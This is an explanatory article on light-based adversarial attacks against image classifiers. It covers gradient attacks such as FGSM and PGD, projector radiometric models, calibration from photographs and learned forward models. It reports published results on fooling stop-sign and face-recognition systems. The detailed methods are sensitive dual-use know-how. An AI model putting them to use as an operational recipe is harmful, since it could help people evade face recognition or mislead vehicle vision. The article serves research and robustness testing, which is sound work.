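# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers with projected and modulated light

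## How can light make an image classifier give the wrong label?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "stop sign" or "coffee mug", to a digital picture. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the classifier's input that produces a wrong label. In a light-based attack, the attacker makes that change with a projector, a lamp or a laser. The light falls on the scene or enters the lens and slightly changes the picture the camera records, so the classifier returns the wrong label even though nobody has touched the object or the computer.

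Research on these attacks grew out of work on image files. In 2013, two teams independently found that a computer can calculate small changes to a picture that change a neural network's answer, according to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025). *Projecting Trouble* (Nichols and Jasper, 2018) reported the first projector experiment. The newest projector attack appeared in *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) in November 2026.

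### From pixels to a label

A picture reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training has fixed the weights in those sums. Out of the last layer comes one raw score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

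p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

If a classifier gives "stop sign", "speed limit" and "mug" logits of 2, 1 and 0, it converts them to 67, 24 and 9 per cent and returns "stop sign". Only the differences between logits affect the percentages, so adding 5 to all three would leave them unchanged. An attacker therefore only has to get the right class's logit below that of some other class.

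Newer vision-language models of the CLIP type score how well each text label in a list matches the picture. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models then apply the same softmax as earlier classifiers, and an attacker can exploit them in the same way.

### Which way to change each pixel

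An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

Random changes to an image rarely make a classifier give the wrong label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. Noise changes some pixels in ways that favor the wrong label and others in ways that work against it, and on average these effects cancel. An attacker tries to make all the pixel changes favor the wrong label.

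An attacker can use the gradient of the loss to find which pixel changes would increase a network's error. The loss measures that error and is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Developers train a network by computing how the loss would change with each weight and adjusting the weights to reduce it. An attacker runs nearly the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change with each *pixel*. This gives one number per pixel value, positive where brightening raises the loss and negative where darkening raises it.

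The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses only the signs of these numbers. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

A toy classifier with four grey pixels shows the arithmetic. Let its score be

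z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.9

and let the probability of "stop sign" be 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with "not a stop sign" as the only alternative. The picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.4, which gives "stop sign" 60 per cent. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights, or about (−0.8, 1.2, −0.4, 0.8). With ε = 0.1 the attacker therefore darkens the first and third pixels by a tenth and brightens the second and fourth, and the picture becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6). The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.8, to −0.4. "Stop sign" is down to 40 per cent and the label flips.

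If the attacker could only brighten pixels, as is roughly the case with a lamp, only the second and fourth pixels would be useful. The score would drop by 0.5 instead of 0.8, leaving "stop sign" at 47.5 per cent, just low enough for the attack to work.

A change of a tenth is easy to notice in a picture with four pixels. Real pictures have many more pixels, and each one adds to the change in the score. If there are n weights with an average size of m, the score moves by ε × m × n, so a tiny ε can produce a large shift when n is in the hundreds of thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on handwritten 3s and 7s. Their classifier mislabelled 1.6 per cent of the clean digits and 99 per cent after a single step with ε = 0.25, which is a big step, though people can still read the digits. They also changed the label that a deep network trained on photographs gave to a picture,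 using an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

For a linear classifier like the toy one, the sign step is the most damaging change possible within the limit ε. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting picture is reliable only near that picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the set of allowed changes, the method returns to the nearest point inside it. (This return is the "projection" in the name, which is unrelated to light projectors.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. For each of five pictures, they started it from 100,000 random points and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, without outliers. They conjectured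 that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from small images and a simple allowed set, in which each pixel may change by up to ε, whereas the changes a lamp can make to a photograph form a much more irregular set.

Both methods attack one fixed picture, but a camera never takes the same picture twice. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average loss over random changes of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, redrawn at every step. Athalye and colleagues used it to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times, something else wrong 16 times, and "turtle" twice. Covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger change, which is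 easier to see.

### The file, the object or the light

A camera pixel records, roughly, the share of light that a surface reflects multiplied by the light that arrives there. Take a patch of wall that reflects 60 per cent. Under room light of strength 0.5 it gives a pixel value of 0.30. If a lamp adds 0.1, the value rises to 0.36. The same lamp on a dark patch that reflects 10 per cent lifts the pixel from 0.05 to 0.06. So a change in the light does change the picture, but by an amount that depends on the surface, and the attacker sets the light and never the pixel. (Real cameras also apply a brightness curve and mix colours, which this sum leaves out.)

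In *SPAA*, Huang and Ling (2020) describe a picture as the output of a camera function with two inputs, the light and the physical scene. They sort attacks by what the attacker alters, which can be the light, the scene, or the picture after the camera has produced it.

| | Digital file | Object | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Pixel values after capture | The surface, through stickers, patches or prints | The light on the scene or in the lens |
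| Access needed | The data path into the classifier | The object itself | Usually a line of sight |
| How long it lasts | One file | Until someone removes it | While the source is on |
| Main limit | How much change the attacker allows | Printable colours, and what the camera can register | Power, surface colour and other light |

The digital attack is the strongest and the easiest to study, but it assumes that the attacker can feed data straight into the classifier. If the classifier gets its images from a camera on a car or a wall, the attacker would first have to break into the computer. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this assumption by printing adversarial pictures, photographing the prints with a phone and giving the photographs to the classifier. A large fraction of the photographs still fooled it, even though the pictures had not been adjusted for the printer or the camera.

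In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it as a speed limit of 45. The attack succeeded in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. These success rates are high for a targeted attack, though the researchers had built the road-sign classifiers themselves. The stickers are also plainly visible, because a change too faint for the camera's sensor to detect cannot affect the classifier. Eykholt and colleagues therefore designed them to look like graffiti.

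Light avoids some of the drawbacks of stickers and other physical changes. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) presents the lack of contact as the main attraction, because nobody has to paint, move or replace the object. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) puts more emphasis on timing. A sticker on a stop sign affects every passing car, much as removing the sign would, and somebody eventually notices. A projector can be turned on for one car and then off, leaving nothing behind. The pattern can also change from moment to moment, and a new target label requires only a new image file instead of a new print.

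A projector has limited power and can add light but not remove what is already there. Lovisotto and colleagues estimate that a 2,000-lumen projector puts about 2,000 lux on a square metre, compared with roughly 500 lux in an office and 18,000 outdoors on a sunny day. The projector also needs a clear view of the object, and a pattern that works for one camera position may fail from another. The pattern is calculated for particular lighting, so the calculation no longer holds if someone switches on a lamp or the sun comes out. An attacker also can't simply project a finished digital attack. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried this without correcting for the projector and the surface, the classifier still gave the right label.

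### What the attacker knows and can do

A success rate means little without the threat model, the list of assumptions about the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. In Lovisotto and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants a car's software to miss a stop sign and can aim a projector at the sign from nearby without touching it. They consider both an attacker who has the full detection model and one who does not.

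In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be labels with or without probabilities. The attacker can then estimate a gradient from repeated queries, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. That takes little effort against an online service, but much more if each query requires projecting a pattern and taking a photograph. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. *CAPAA* (2025) reports that projected-light attacks often fail to transfer in this way when the pattern was optimised for a single classifier.

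The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe only what the attacker knows about the classifier. An attacker using light also has to know how the camera turns light into pixel values and how each part of the scene reflects light towards it. Huang and Ling measured both in advance for each set-up, and kept the objects and room light fixed. Even the black-box version of the attack by Gnanasambandam and colleagues relies on a measured model of the projector, surface and camera. Most of these experiments assume more knowledge than an outsider would have without ever seeing a picture from the victim's camera, so published success rates provide little evidence of what such a person could do.

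Measuring the camera is less of an obstacle when a defender runs the attack, because a laboratory can measure its own camera as carefully as it likes. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box attacks. Zhao and colleagues argue for such tests on vision-language models. In their simulations, a single small triangle of coloured light cut the accuracy of four CLIP-type models from 93–98 per cent to 11–36 per cent. Huang and Ling propose using such attacks to protect people from visual recognition they have not agreed to, though the 13 set-ups in their experiments used objects, not people.

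## What can a projector add to a scene, and what can it not?

A projector changes the light on an object, and that change has to pass through the object's surface and the camera before it reaches a classifier. An ordinary digital attack loses its effect on the way. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore built their own method, OPAD (short for "optical adversarial attack"), around an equation for what the camera records at each pixel:

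g = V M(f) + b

The input f is the value of the projection pattern at one point, given as three numbers from 0 to 1 for red, green and blue. The output g is the red, green and blue value of the matching pixel in the photograph.

M is the projector's radiometric response, the nonlinear relation between the input value and the light emitted. Many projectors roughly follow a power curve. With an exponent of 2.2, an input of 0.5 produces about 22 per cent of the full output. The curve depends on the projector, not the scene.

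V is a 3 by 3 colour-mixing matrix that describes what happens to light after it leaves the projector. Its first column gives the amounts that red light at full power adds to the camera's red, green and blue values, and the other columns do the same for green and blue light. *A Projection System with Radiometric Compensation for Screen Imperfections* (Nayar, Peri and colleagues, 2003) introduced the matrix to make any wall usable as a cinema screen. Each entry is the sum, over all wavelengths, of the product of three factors: the light that the projector's colour channel emits, the share that the surface reflects, and the sensitivity of the camera's colour channel. An entry is large only if all three overlap in wavelength. Neighbouring channels also overlap, and on a brightly coloured test screen the projector's red light raised the camera's green values as well in every region that Nayar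 and colleagues examined.

The last term, b, is the ambient light as the camera would record it with the projector dark. Both V and b vary from pixel to pixel, so the model needs about 600,000 numbers for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, plus three response curves.

The equation assumes that each camera pixel receives light from a single projector pixel, which ignores blur, and it puts no upper limit on g, although a real camera saturates. *VIPA* uses a model with the same main parts, but adds blur and caps values at 1.

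The linear model also holds for only one fixed arrangement. Maeda and Iwai (2026), in *Projector radiometric compensation using a 2D spectroradiometer*, still use a linear model with an ambient term, after correcting for the projector's nonlinear response. They point out that the light reaching a surface falls with the square of the distance and with the angle at which it arrives. Moving a projector from one metre to two would cut every entry of V to a quarter, so anyone relying on the old measurements would have to repeat them.

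### Why attacks start from grey

The entries of V and the projector's output cannot be negative, so g can never fall below b. An attack that started with the projector off could therefore only brighten pixels, and this same restriction weakened the attack on the four-pixel toy picture.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues first light the object with a uniform grey, so that they can darken a pixel by withholding some of the light. They treat the photograph under this grey light as the clean image. For a metal stop sign, they used a grey of 140 on a scale from 0 to 255. They report that most classifiers keep the right label under such an even increase in brightness. Huang and Ling also start from grey, at 128, but they do so because their camera produced too much noise in dim light.

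Suppose ambient light gives one colour channel of a pixel on a light-coloured cloth a value of 0.20, and the projector at full power adds 0.40. With a response curve exponent of 2.2, a projected grey of 0.5 adds 0.40 × 0.5^2.2, or about 0.09, which makes the clean value 0.29. Full power would raise the pixel to 0.60 and projecting black would lower it to 0.20, so the attacker can add 0.31 but remove only 0.09.

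The curve causes this imbalance. To have equal room to brighten and darken, the attacker would need a grey of about 0.73, where the projector emits half its full output. But a brighter grey is also easier for people to notice, and the usual measurements leave out the change it makes, because researchers generally compare the attacked picture with the grey-lit picture, not with the scene before the projector was switched on. In the example, the lamp has changed the pixel by 0.09 before the attack begins.

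### Calibration from six photographs

To use the equation, an attacker must know V, M and b for the scene. Photographing the object under each of the projector's 256 input values would supply enough data but take a long time. Gnanasambandam and colleagues need only six photographs because they use the fact that M is the same at every pixel.

Four of the photographs show how the colours mix. The researchers light the scene with a uniform grey of 85, then raise only the red to 140, then only the green, then only the blue. Subtracting the grey photograph from the one with extra red cancels the ambient light and leaves the effect of the added red. If a pixel's red value rises by 0.060, its green by 0.012 and its blue by 0.003, the projector's red light affects the three camera values in the ratio 1 : 0.20 : 0.05. With such ratios for all three colours, a computer can separate any photograph of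 the scene into the parts that come from the projector's red, green and blue light.

The response curve takes two more photographs. One shows the scene under an image that contains all 256 values, repeated across the frame. Each value lands on a different bit of surface, though, so brightness alone would confuse the curve with the object. The researchers remove the object from the calculation with a ratio that also uses the scene under grey 85 and, in the last photograph, under grey 140:

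n = (g − g₈₅) / (g₁₄₀ − g₈₅)

Here g is one unmixed colour channel. The subtractions cancel the ambient light and the division cancels the reflectance, so n depends only on the value sent to the projector. With the 2.2 curve, an input of 200 gives n ≈ 2.8 on both the light cloth and a surface that reflects a tenth as much. Plotting n against the input over the whole frame and fitting a rising curve gives the shape of M. The remaining scale factors and offsets come from the same six photographs.

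The model becomes unreliable near both ends of the input range. At the bright end the curve is steep, so a small error in f causes a large error in the light. With an exponent of 2.2, an error of 0.01 at f = 0.9 changes the output by about 0.019. The curve is nearly flat at the dark end, which makes it hard for the attacker to work back accurately from a desired brightness to a projector value. An error of 0.01 in the brightness at f = 0.1 shifts the estimated input by about 0.07. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore keep the pattern in a middle range.

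This precaution greatly limits how much the projector can brighten the scene. If the attacker stays between 0.2 and 0.8, the cloth pixel's value can still fall by 0.08, almost as much as before. But it can rise by only 0.16 instead of 0.31, because the projector adds most of its light at the steep top of the curve.

### The feasible set

The same projector has very different effects on other surfaces. The table repeats the calculation, with the full input range, for a dark surface and for a pixel that room light has almost saturated.

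| Pixel | Ambient light | Projector at full power | Value under grey 0.5 | Can add | Can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light cloth | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Dark surface | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Nearly saturated | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

On the dark surface, the whole range is about ten steps of an 8-bit image, and only two of them darken the pixel. In the saturated case, most of the added light is lost because the camera cannot record values above 1. If the ambient light alone gave 0.95, the projected grey would already raise the pixel to its maximum, so the attacker could not brighten it further and could darken it by at most 0.05.

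With three colours, the range of possible changes at a pixel becomes a solid shape. The projector's inputs fill a cube, since red, green and blue can each take any value from 0 to 1. The response curve moves points around inside the cube, and V then stretches and tilts it into a slanted box whose three edges are the columns of V. Measured from the clean value, this box contains every change that the projector can make at that pixel. The boxes of all pixels together form the feasible set, which Gnanasambandam and colleagues write as Ω:

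Ω = { V M(f) − V M(f₀), for every pattern f with values from 0 to 1 }

where f₀ is the starting grey.

The volume of each box is the absolute value of the determinant of V. If the cloth reflects all three colours equally and the channels do not overlap, that volume is 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.064. Red paint that reflects as much red but a tenth as much green and blue gives 0.40 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.00064, a hundred times less. The box is still long in the red direction but very narrow in the other two, so an attacker can make the paint a brighter or darker red but can do very little to make it blue. A matrix that flattens the box like this is called "nearly singular".

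Lovisotto and colleagues independently arrived at much the same idea when they projected 27 colours onto a stop sign and recorded the colours that resulted. These depended on the projector's strength and distance, the ambient light, the camera's exposure and the surface. Most projections leave the sign reddish, whereas a sticker can make part of it black or white.

Daylight weakens an attack even before any pixel saturates if the camera shortens its exposure to adapt to the bright light. In the equation, ambient light alone shifts the box without shrinking it, but a shorter exposure scales down every entry of V, which shrinks the box. A 2,000-lumen projector supplies about four fifths of the light on a square-metre sign in an office, but only a tenth in full sun. If the camera keeps the picture equally bright in both places, each edge of the box is an eighth as long in the sun as in the office.

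The material of an object matters as well as its colour. Rough fabric scatters light in all directions, so some of every projected colour reaches the camera wherever the camera is. A shiny surface reflects most of the light in one direction. A camera in the path of that reflection records glare, and a camera elsewhere receives little of the pattern. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say an apple is hard to attack for this reason, and a bright red shirt is hard to attack because its red values are already too high.

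In a shadow that the projector's light cannot reach, V is zero and the box shrinks to a point. Huang and Ling computed a digital attack on a photograph of a bucket without accounting for this limit, then looked for a projection that would reproduce it. The digital attack had put strong patterns in the bucket's shadow, where no projection could produce them.

Besides the feasible set, the attack is limited by a perturbation budget, the largest change to the captured image that the attacker will allow. Suppose the budget is 0.05 per pixel value, as in half of OPAD's main experiments. On the light cloth, the projector can brighten or darken a pixel by more than that, so the budget is the tighter limit. On the dark surface, it cannot change a pixel by as much as 0.05, so the feasible set is the tighter limit. Doubling the budget to 0.10 would nearly double the possible change on the cloth but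 make no difference on the dark surface.

For a linear classifier, the boundary between two labels is a flat plane in the space of all possible images. An attack can succeed only if some change within both limits moves the image across that plane. OPAD's optimiser therefore brings every step back within those limits. Gnanasambandam and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a single-step attack on a cardigan. Without the restriction, the computed picture fooled the classifier but contained colours that the projector could not produce. When they applied the restriction, the classifier labelled both the computed picture and the real photograph "sweatshirt".

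The feasible set shows which pictures a projector can produce, but someone still has to find out whether a deep network mislabels any of them. The researchers' claim that they can use this theory to determine exactly which objects an attacker can and cannot attack is therefore too strong for deep networks.

### Results on four objects

The main OPAD experiment used a cardigan, a teddy bear, a basketball and a mug. For each object, the researchers chose four target labels and attacked two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, under two ways of measuring the budget. All 64 attacks were white-box. Each ran 20 steps of PGD and used one gradient for every 8-by-8 block of pixels, because the lenses might blur finer detail.

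Of the 64 attacks, 31 succeeded. The table gives the successes out of four for each pair of object and target.

| Target label | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wool | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Buckler (a small shield) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All, out of 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Success depended far more on the object than on anything else. Of 32 attacks on each classifier, 17 fooled VGG-16 and 14 fooled ResNet-50, a gap that chance could easily produce. The two kinds of budget gave 16 and 15 successes, and the four targets each gave between 6 and 9 out of 16.

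Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute the differences between objects to the feasible set. The cardigan fits this explanation well. The attacks made the classifier label it "shield" and "jug" every time, as well as "poncho" and "wool", which might have been easier targets because they are close to "cardigan" in meaning.

The teddy bear fits less well. Its soft, rough surface should make it easy to attack, yet 13 of 16 attacks failed. Its fur may have been too dark, or the classifiers may recognise teddy bears very reliably. The published tables cannot show which explanation is right, because they give success rates and the classifiers' confidence but not the size of each object's feasible set. Running the same attacks digitally on the same four photographs would help. If those attacks also failed on the teddy bear, the cause would be the classifier rather than the optics.

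The experiment used only one example of each object, so it shows only that success with the same projector and method can range from about a fifth of attempts to all of them. The average of 48 per cent is therefore a poor predictor of success on another object.

How strong an attack must be also depends on the target label. In a separate test, the researchers tried to make the classifier label a book as a comic book and as a pretzel, using budgets of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on their scale. The comic book label required 1.0 and the pretzel label 1.5. Both patterns were visible, and the researchers say they cannot make OPAD unnoticeable. With a projector, the smallest change that works depends on what light the surface can reflect to the camera as well as on the classifier, whereas in a digital attack it depends on the classifier alone.

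### One colour correction for the whole picture

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues had already used a simpler calibration to project patterns onto people's faces in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020). Face recognition systems turn each picture of a face into a list of numbers and accept two pictures as the same person if their lists are similar enough. The patterns were meant to make the wearer either match someone else or fail to match their own picture.

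Nguyen and colleagues aligned the pattern by matching points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, between the camera's and the projector's views. They photographed test patterns projected on a white background and fitted a single function to undo the colour distortion. They assumed that a photograph of the face with the light projected on it is the sum of a photograph of the face and a photograph of the light.

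The method treats skin like the white background. In OPAD's terms, it uses one V for the whole picture. If the attack calls for an extra 0.10 on a patch of skin that reflects 60 per cent as much light as the background, the camera records only 0.06, and even less on darker areas such as eyebrows.

It nevertheless worked well on faces. Of 25 people who tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded against the open-source system FaceNet and 21 against another, SphereFace. Fifteen succeeded against a commercial system, for which the researchers reused patterns computed on FaceNet. Of ten people who tried to avoid a match with themselves, all succeeded against each open-source system and seven against the commercial one.

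The test conditions favored the attacker. Each attempt lasted about 30 seconds while the person moved their head, and counted as a success if any captured picture's score passed the threshold. The researchers adjusted the projector's brightness by hand when necessary. They list strong room light, poor focus and light that covered most of the face as causes of failure.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues compared the two calibrations on a book. They replaced the face-matching loss in Nguyen and colleagues' method with an image classifier's loss, so that only the calibration differed. They used both versions to attack VGG-16 with the same 15 randomly chosen targets, including "black swan", "espresso maker" and "bobsleigh". OPAD succeeded on 10 of the 15 targets, and the single colour correction succeeded on 3.

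OPAD reached all three targets that the simpler method reached, plus seven that it did not. If the two methods were equally good, each of those seven differences would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that all seven would favour the same method would be 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 0.016. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference on this book. But all 15 attacks used the same object and set-up, and the gap might be much smaller on a surface with a uniform colour.

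That may partly explain why the cruder method did so well on faces. Skin varies less in colour than many printed covers, so a hand-tuned correction can come close over much of it. The 30-second attempts also gave the method many chances.

### When the projector is too poor to calibrate

OPAD's calibration requires a projector that behaves predictably. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted captured brightness against input for a small portable projector and a phone camera, but the points overlapped too much to give an accurate response curve. The projector's real resolution was also lower than that of the images it accepted, and photographs of its projections showed moiré, the false stripes that appear when the projector's refresh rate and the camera's shutter do not match.

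They limited the attack to patterns that the projector could reproduce, rather than correcting the distortions precisely. To deal with the low resolution, they divided the pattern into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and penalized differences between neighbouring values within a patch, because a pattern of nearly uniform patches loses little when the projector merges pixels.

They limited each colour channel to the range where its response looked roughly linear, which was 63 to 242 for red, 25 to 216 for green and 25 to 204 for blue. Because these limits were estimates, the program shifted them randomly by up to 5 at each step. It also added simulated moiré to the pattern during optimisation so that the result would not depend on a clean image.

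The last restriction was to use only greyscale patterns. This excludes most of the feasible set, because the red, green and blue inputs must rise and fall together, along a single line through the cube. Still, in most comparisons the grey patterns produced higher similarity scores after projection than coloured ones did. The projector reproduced the grey patterns more accurately, which helped the attacker more than a wider choice of colours did.

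Jiang and colleagues tested projected attacks on five real people, two model heads, two resin masks and a silicone mask. Similarity to the target person was on average 14 per cent lower in photographs of the projected attack than in the digital version. For the real people, with patterns computed and tested on the face recognition model ArcFace, the average score fell from 0.77 to 0.67, still above ArcFace's match threshold of 0.28. Nearly all attacks passed the thresholds of the three models tested. Each score was the best of three photographs.

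These results show that an attacker can succeed without precise calibration, but they give weaker evidence that the adaptations are the reason. The researchers tested the adaptations separately on one white plastic head with one target face. On ArcFace, the score after projection was 0.69 with neither adaptation, 0.71 with the resolution adaptation and 0.74 with the colour adaptation. All three scores are far above the threshold, so the attack would have worked without either adaptation. A white head is also about the easiest surface to project onto. The adaptations might matter more on darker or more colourful surfaces, where the attacker has a smaller margin.

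## How does a gradient get from the classifier back to the projector?

An attacker with a projector needs the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to each value in the projection pattern, not each pixel of the photograph. Huang and Ling point out that the project-and-capture process linking the pattern to the photograph has no analytical gradient. The process is physical, so a computer can't differentiate it as it could a program.

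The attacker could measure the gradient by raising one value in the pattern at a time and photographing the scene each time to see how the loss changes. Huang and Ling's patterns have 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, so one gradient step would require 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 photographs. Their equipment took 500 photographs in three minutes. At that rate, one step would take almost 20 hours, and their attack's 50 steps would take about 41 days.

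The measurements would also be poor. On the light cloth from the earlier examples, raising a projected grey of 0.5 by 0.01 changes the photograph by about 0.004, which is one step of an 8-bit image. On the dark surface the change is a tenth of a step, too small for the camera to record.

### The chain rule through a model of the light

The way out is to replace the real process with a forward model while computing the attack. The pattern goes into the forward model, the model's predicted photograph goes into the classifier, and the loss comes out at the end. Every operation in this sequence has a known derivative, so the computer can apply the chain rule:

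∂L/∂x_j = Σ_i (∂L/∂I_i) × (∂I_i/∂x_j)

Here L is the loss, x_j is one value in the projection pattern, and I_i is one value in the predicted photograph. The sum runs over the whole photograph because one projector pixel can light several camera pixels. The first factor is the gradient that a digital attack would use. The second comes from the forward model and measures how the pattern changes the photograph.

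OPAD's equation from the previous section can supply the second factor. With a response exponent of 2.2 and a light cloth to which the projector adds 0.40 at full power, the derivative at a grey of 0.5 is 0.40 × 2.2 × 0.5^1.2, or about 0.38. If the classifier's gradient at that pixel is 1.2, the gradient for the projector value is 1.2 × 0.38, or about 0.46. On the dark surface it is 0.046, and in a shadow it is zero. The optimiser therefore makes its changes mainly where the projector has an effect, without a separate rule about shadows or dark paint.

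However, a gradient describes only small changes. If room light and the projected grey together push a pixel past the camera's maximum, a model that caps values at 1 gives that pixel a gradient of zero. The attacker might still be able to darken the pixel by dimming the projector a lot, but the gradient does not show this.

The second factor, written out in full, would be a table of about 45 billion entries for Huang and Ling's camera images of 320 by 240 pixels. The computer avoids writing out this table by starting from the loss and multiplying backwards through one operation at a time, as in the training of any neural network. This gives all 196,608 derivatives in a single pass. For each scene, Huang and Ling computed 33 patterns in 34 seconds and took another 17 seconds to project and photograph them all.

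Computer graphics researchers call a program with such derivatives a differentiable renderer. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 28 works on attacks that use these programs. Fifteen change an object's texture, and only two change the lighting. Hull and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene. The two lighting attacks also had far fewer values to adjust than a projector does, since one adjusted the coefficients of a smooth overall illumination and the other point lights.

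### PCNet, a forward model learned from photographs

OPAD's equation requires the camera and projector images to be aligned already. Huang and Ling instead trained a neural network, PCNet, to imitate the whole process from projection to photograph for one scene. PCNet takes the projection pattern, a photograph of the scene under plain grey light, and a mask of the areas that the projector's light reaches directly, and it predicts the resulting photograph. One part of it, WarpingNet, handles geometry, and another, ShadingNet, handles colour and light.

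WarpingNet computes which point of the pattern appears at each camera pixel. It starts with an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch, rotate and slant the pattern. A thin-plate spline then bends the result smoothly, like a sheet of metal pushed at a few control points. Finally, a small network adjusts each position slightly to follow details that the spline is too stiff to match.

The projector position that corresponds to a camera pixel usually falls between projector pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. If that position lies a quarter of the way from one projector pixel to the next, the camera pixel gets 75 per cent of its value from the first and 25 per cent from the second. During backpropagation, the same weights divide the camera pixel's gradient between the two projector pixels, so the chain rule still applies across the geometric mapping.

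This design came from *CompenNet++* (Huang and Ling, 2019), a network built to make textured, uneven surfaces usable as screens. Its spline had 76 adjustable numbers. The program combined the three stages into a single list of positions before resampling the image, because each extra round of averaging would have blurred it.

Huang and Ling make the mask by projecting two checkerboards, the second shifted against the first, and photographing the scene under each. A point in direct view of the projector is bright under one checkerboard and dark under the other. A point in shadow receives only light that has bounced off other surfaces, so it looks nearly the same under both. The difference between the photographs therefore separates direct from indirect light, and applying a cut-off value to that difference gives a mask of ones and zeros.

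ShadingNet then has to predict how the warped pattern will look on the scene. Huang and Ling give it a hint, which they call a rough shading image, by multiplying the warped pattern, the mask and the grey-lit photograph together pixel by pixel. The hint can be inaccurate: for a cloth pixel with a value of 0.29 under grey light, a pattern value of 0.8 gives 0.23, while the true result is about 0.44 by the earlier equation. But the hint is larger on light surfaces than on dark ones and vanishes in shadows. ShadingNet's layers combine it with the pattern and the photograph and learn the correction from examples.

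For each scene, the network is trained on 500 colourful, textured pictures, each paired with a photograph of the scene with that picture projected onto it. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match the photographs in pixel values and local structure. This took 6.5 minutes on three graphics cards. The weights then stay fixed, and only the projected pattern changes.

Textured pictures appear to be better training material than plain colours. In their 2019 work, Huang and Ling fitted an older colour-correction method to 125 plain colours and, separately, to 125 textured pictures. Structural similarity to the correct result, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.57 with the textured pictures and 0.52 with the plain colours. Huang and Ling point out that the plain colours had only five brightness levels per channel, while the textured pictures covered the range more evenly.

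To test PCNet, Huang and Ling projected 200 pictures in each of 13 set-ups and compared its predictions with photographs. They repeated the test with a version without the mask or the rough shading image. One of their measures was Delta E (CIEDE2000), a colour difference designed to match human perception. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally cannot see a Delta E below 1, need a close look between 1 and 2, and notice a difference at a glance between 2 and 10.

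The full PCNet had an average error of 3.07 and a structural similarity of 0.947, compared with 3.39 and 0.932 for the reduced version. Together, the mask and the rough shading improve the results, but even without them the network learned most of the process from the 500 pairs. Because Huang and Ling removed both at once, their test doesn't show how much each contributes. Averaging over whole pictures may also understate the benefit for an attack, since the mask matters mainly in shadows, where a digital attack can put much of its change.

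### Attacking the photograph first

A simpler plan is to attack the photograph digitally, then look for a projector pattern that makes the real scene look like the attacked picture. Good tools exist for both steps. For the first, Huang and Ling chose PerC-AL, a digital attack that limits the perceptual colour difference instead of the plain pixel difference. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that larger pixel changes can remain invisible to people when this measure is used.

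For the second step, Huang and Ling used CompenNet++. They trained it on the same pairs as PCNet with input and output exchanged, so it learns to map a photograph to the projector picture that produced it. Given a desired photograph, it returns a projector picture intended to produce that photograph.

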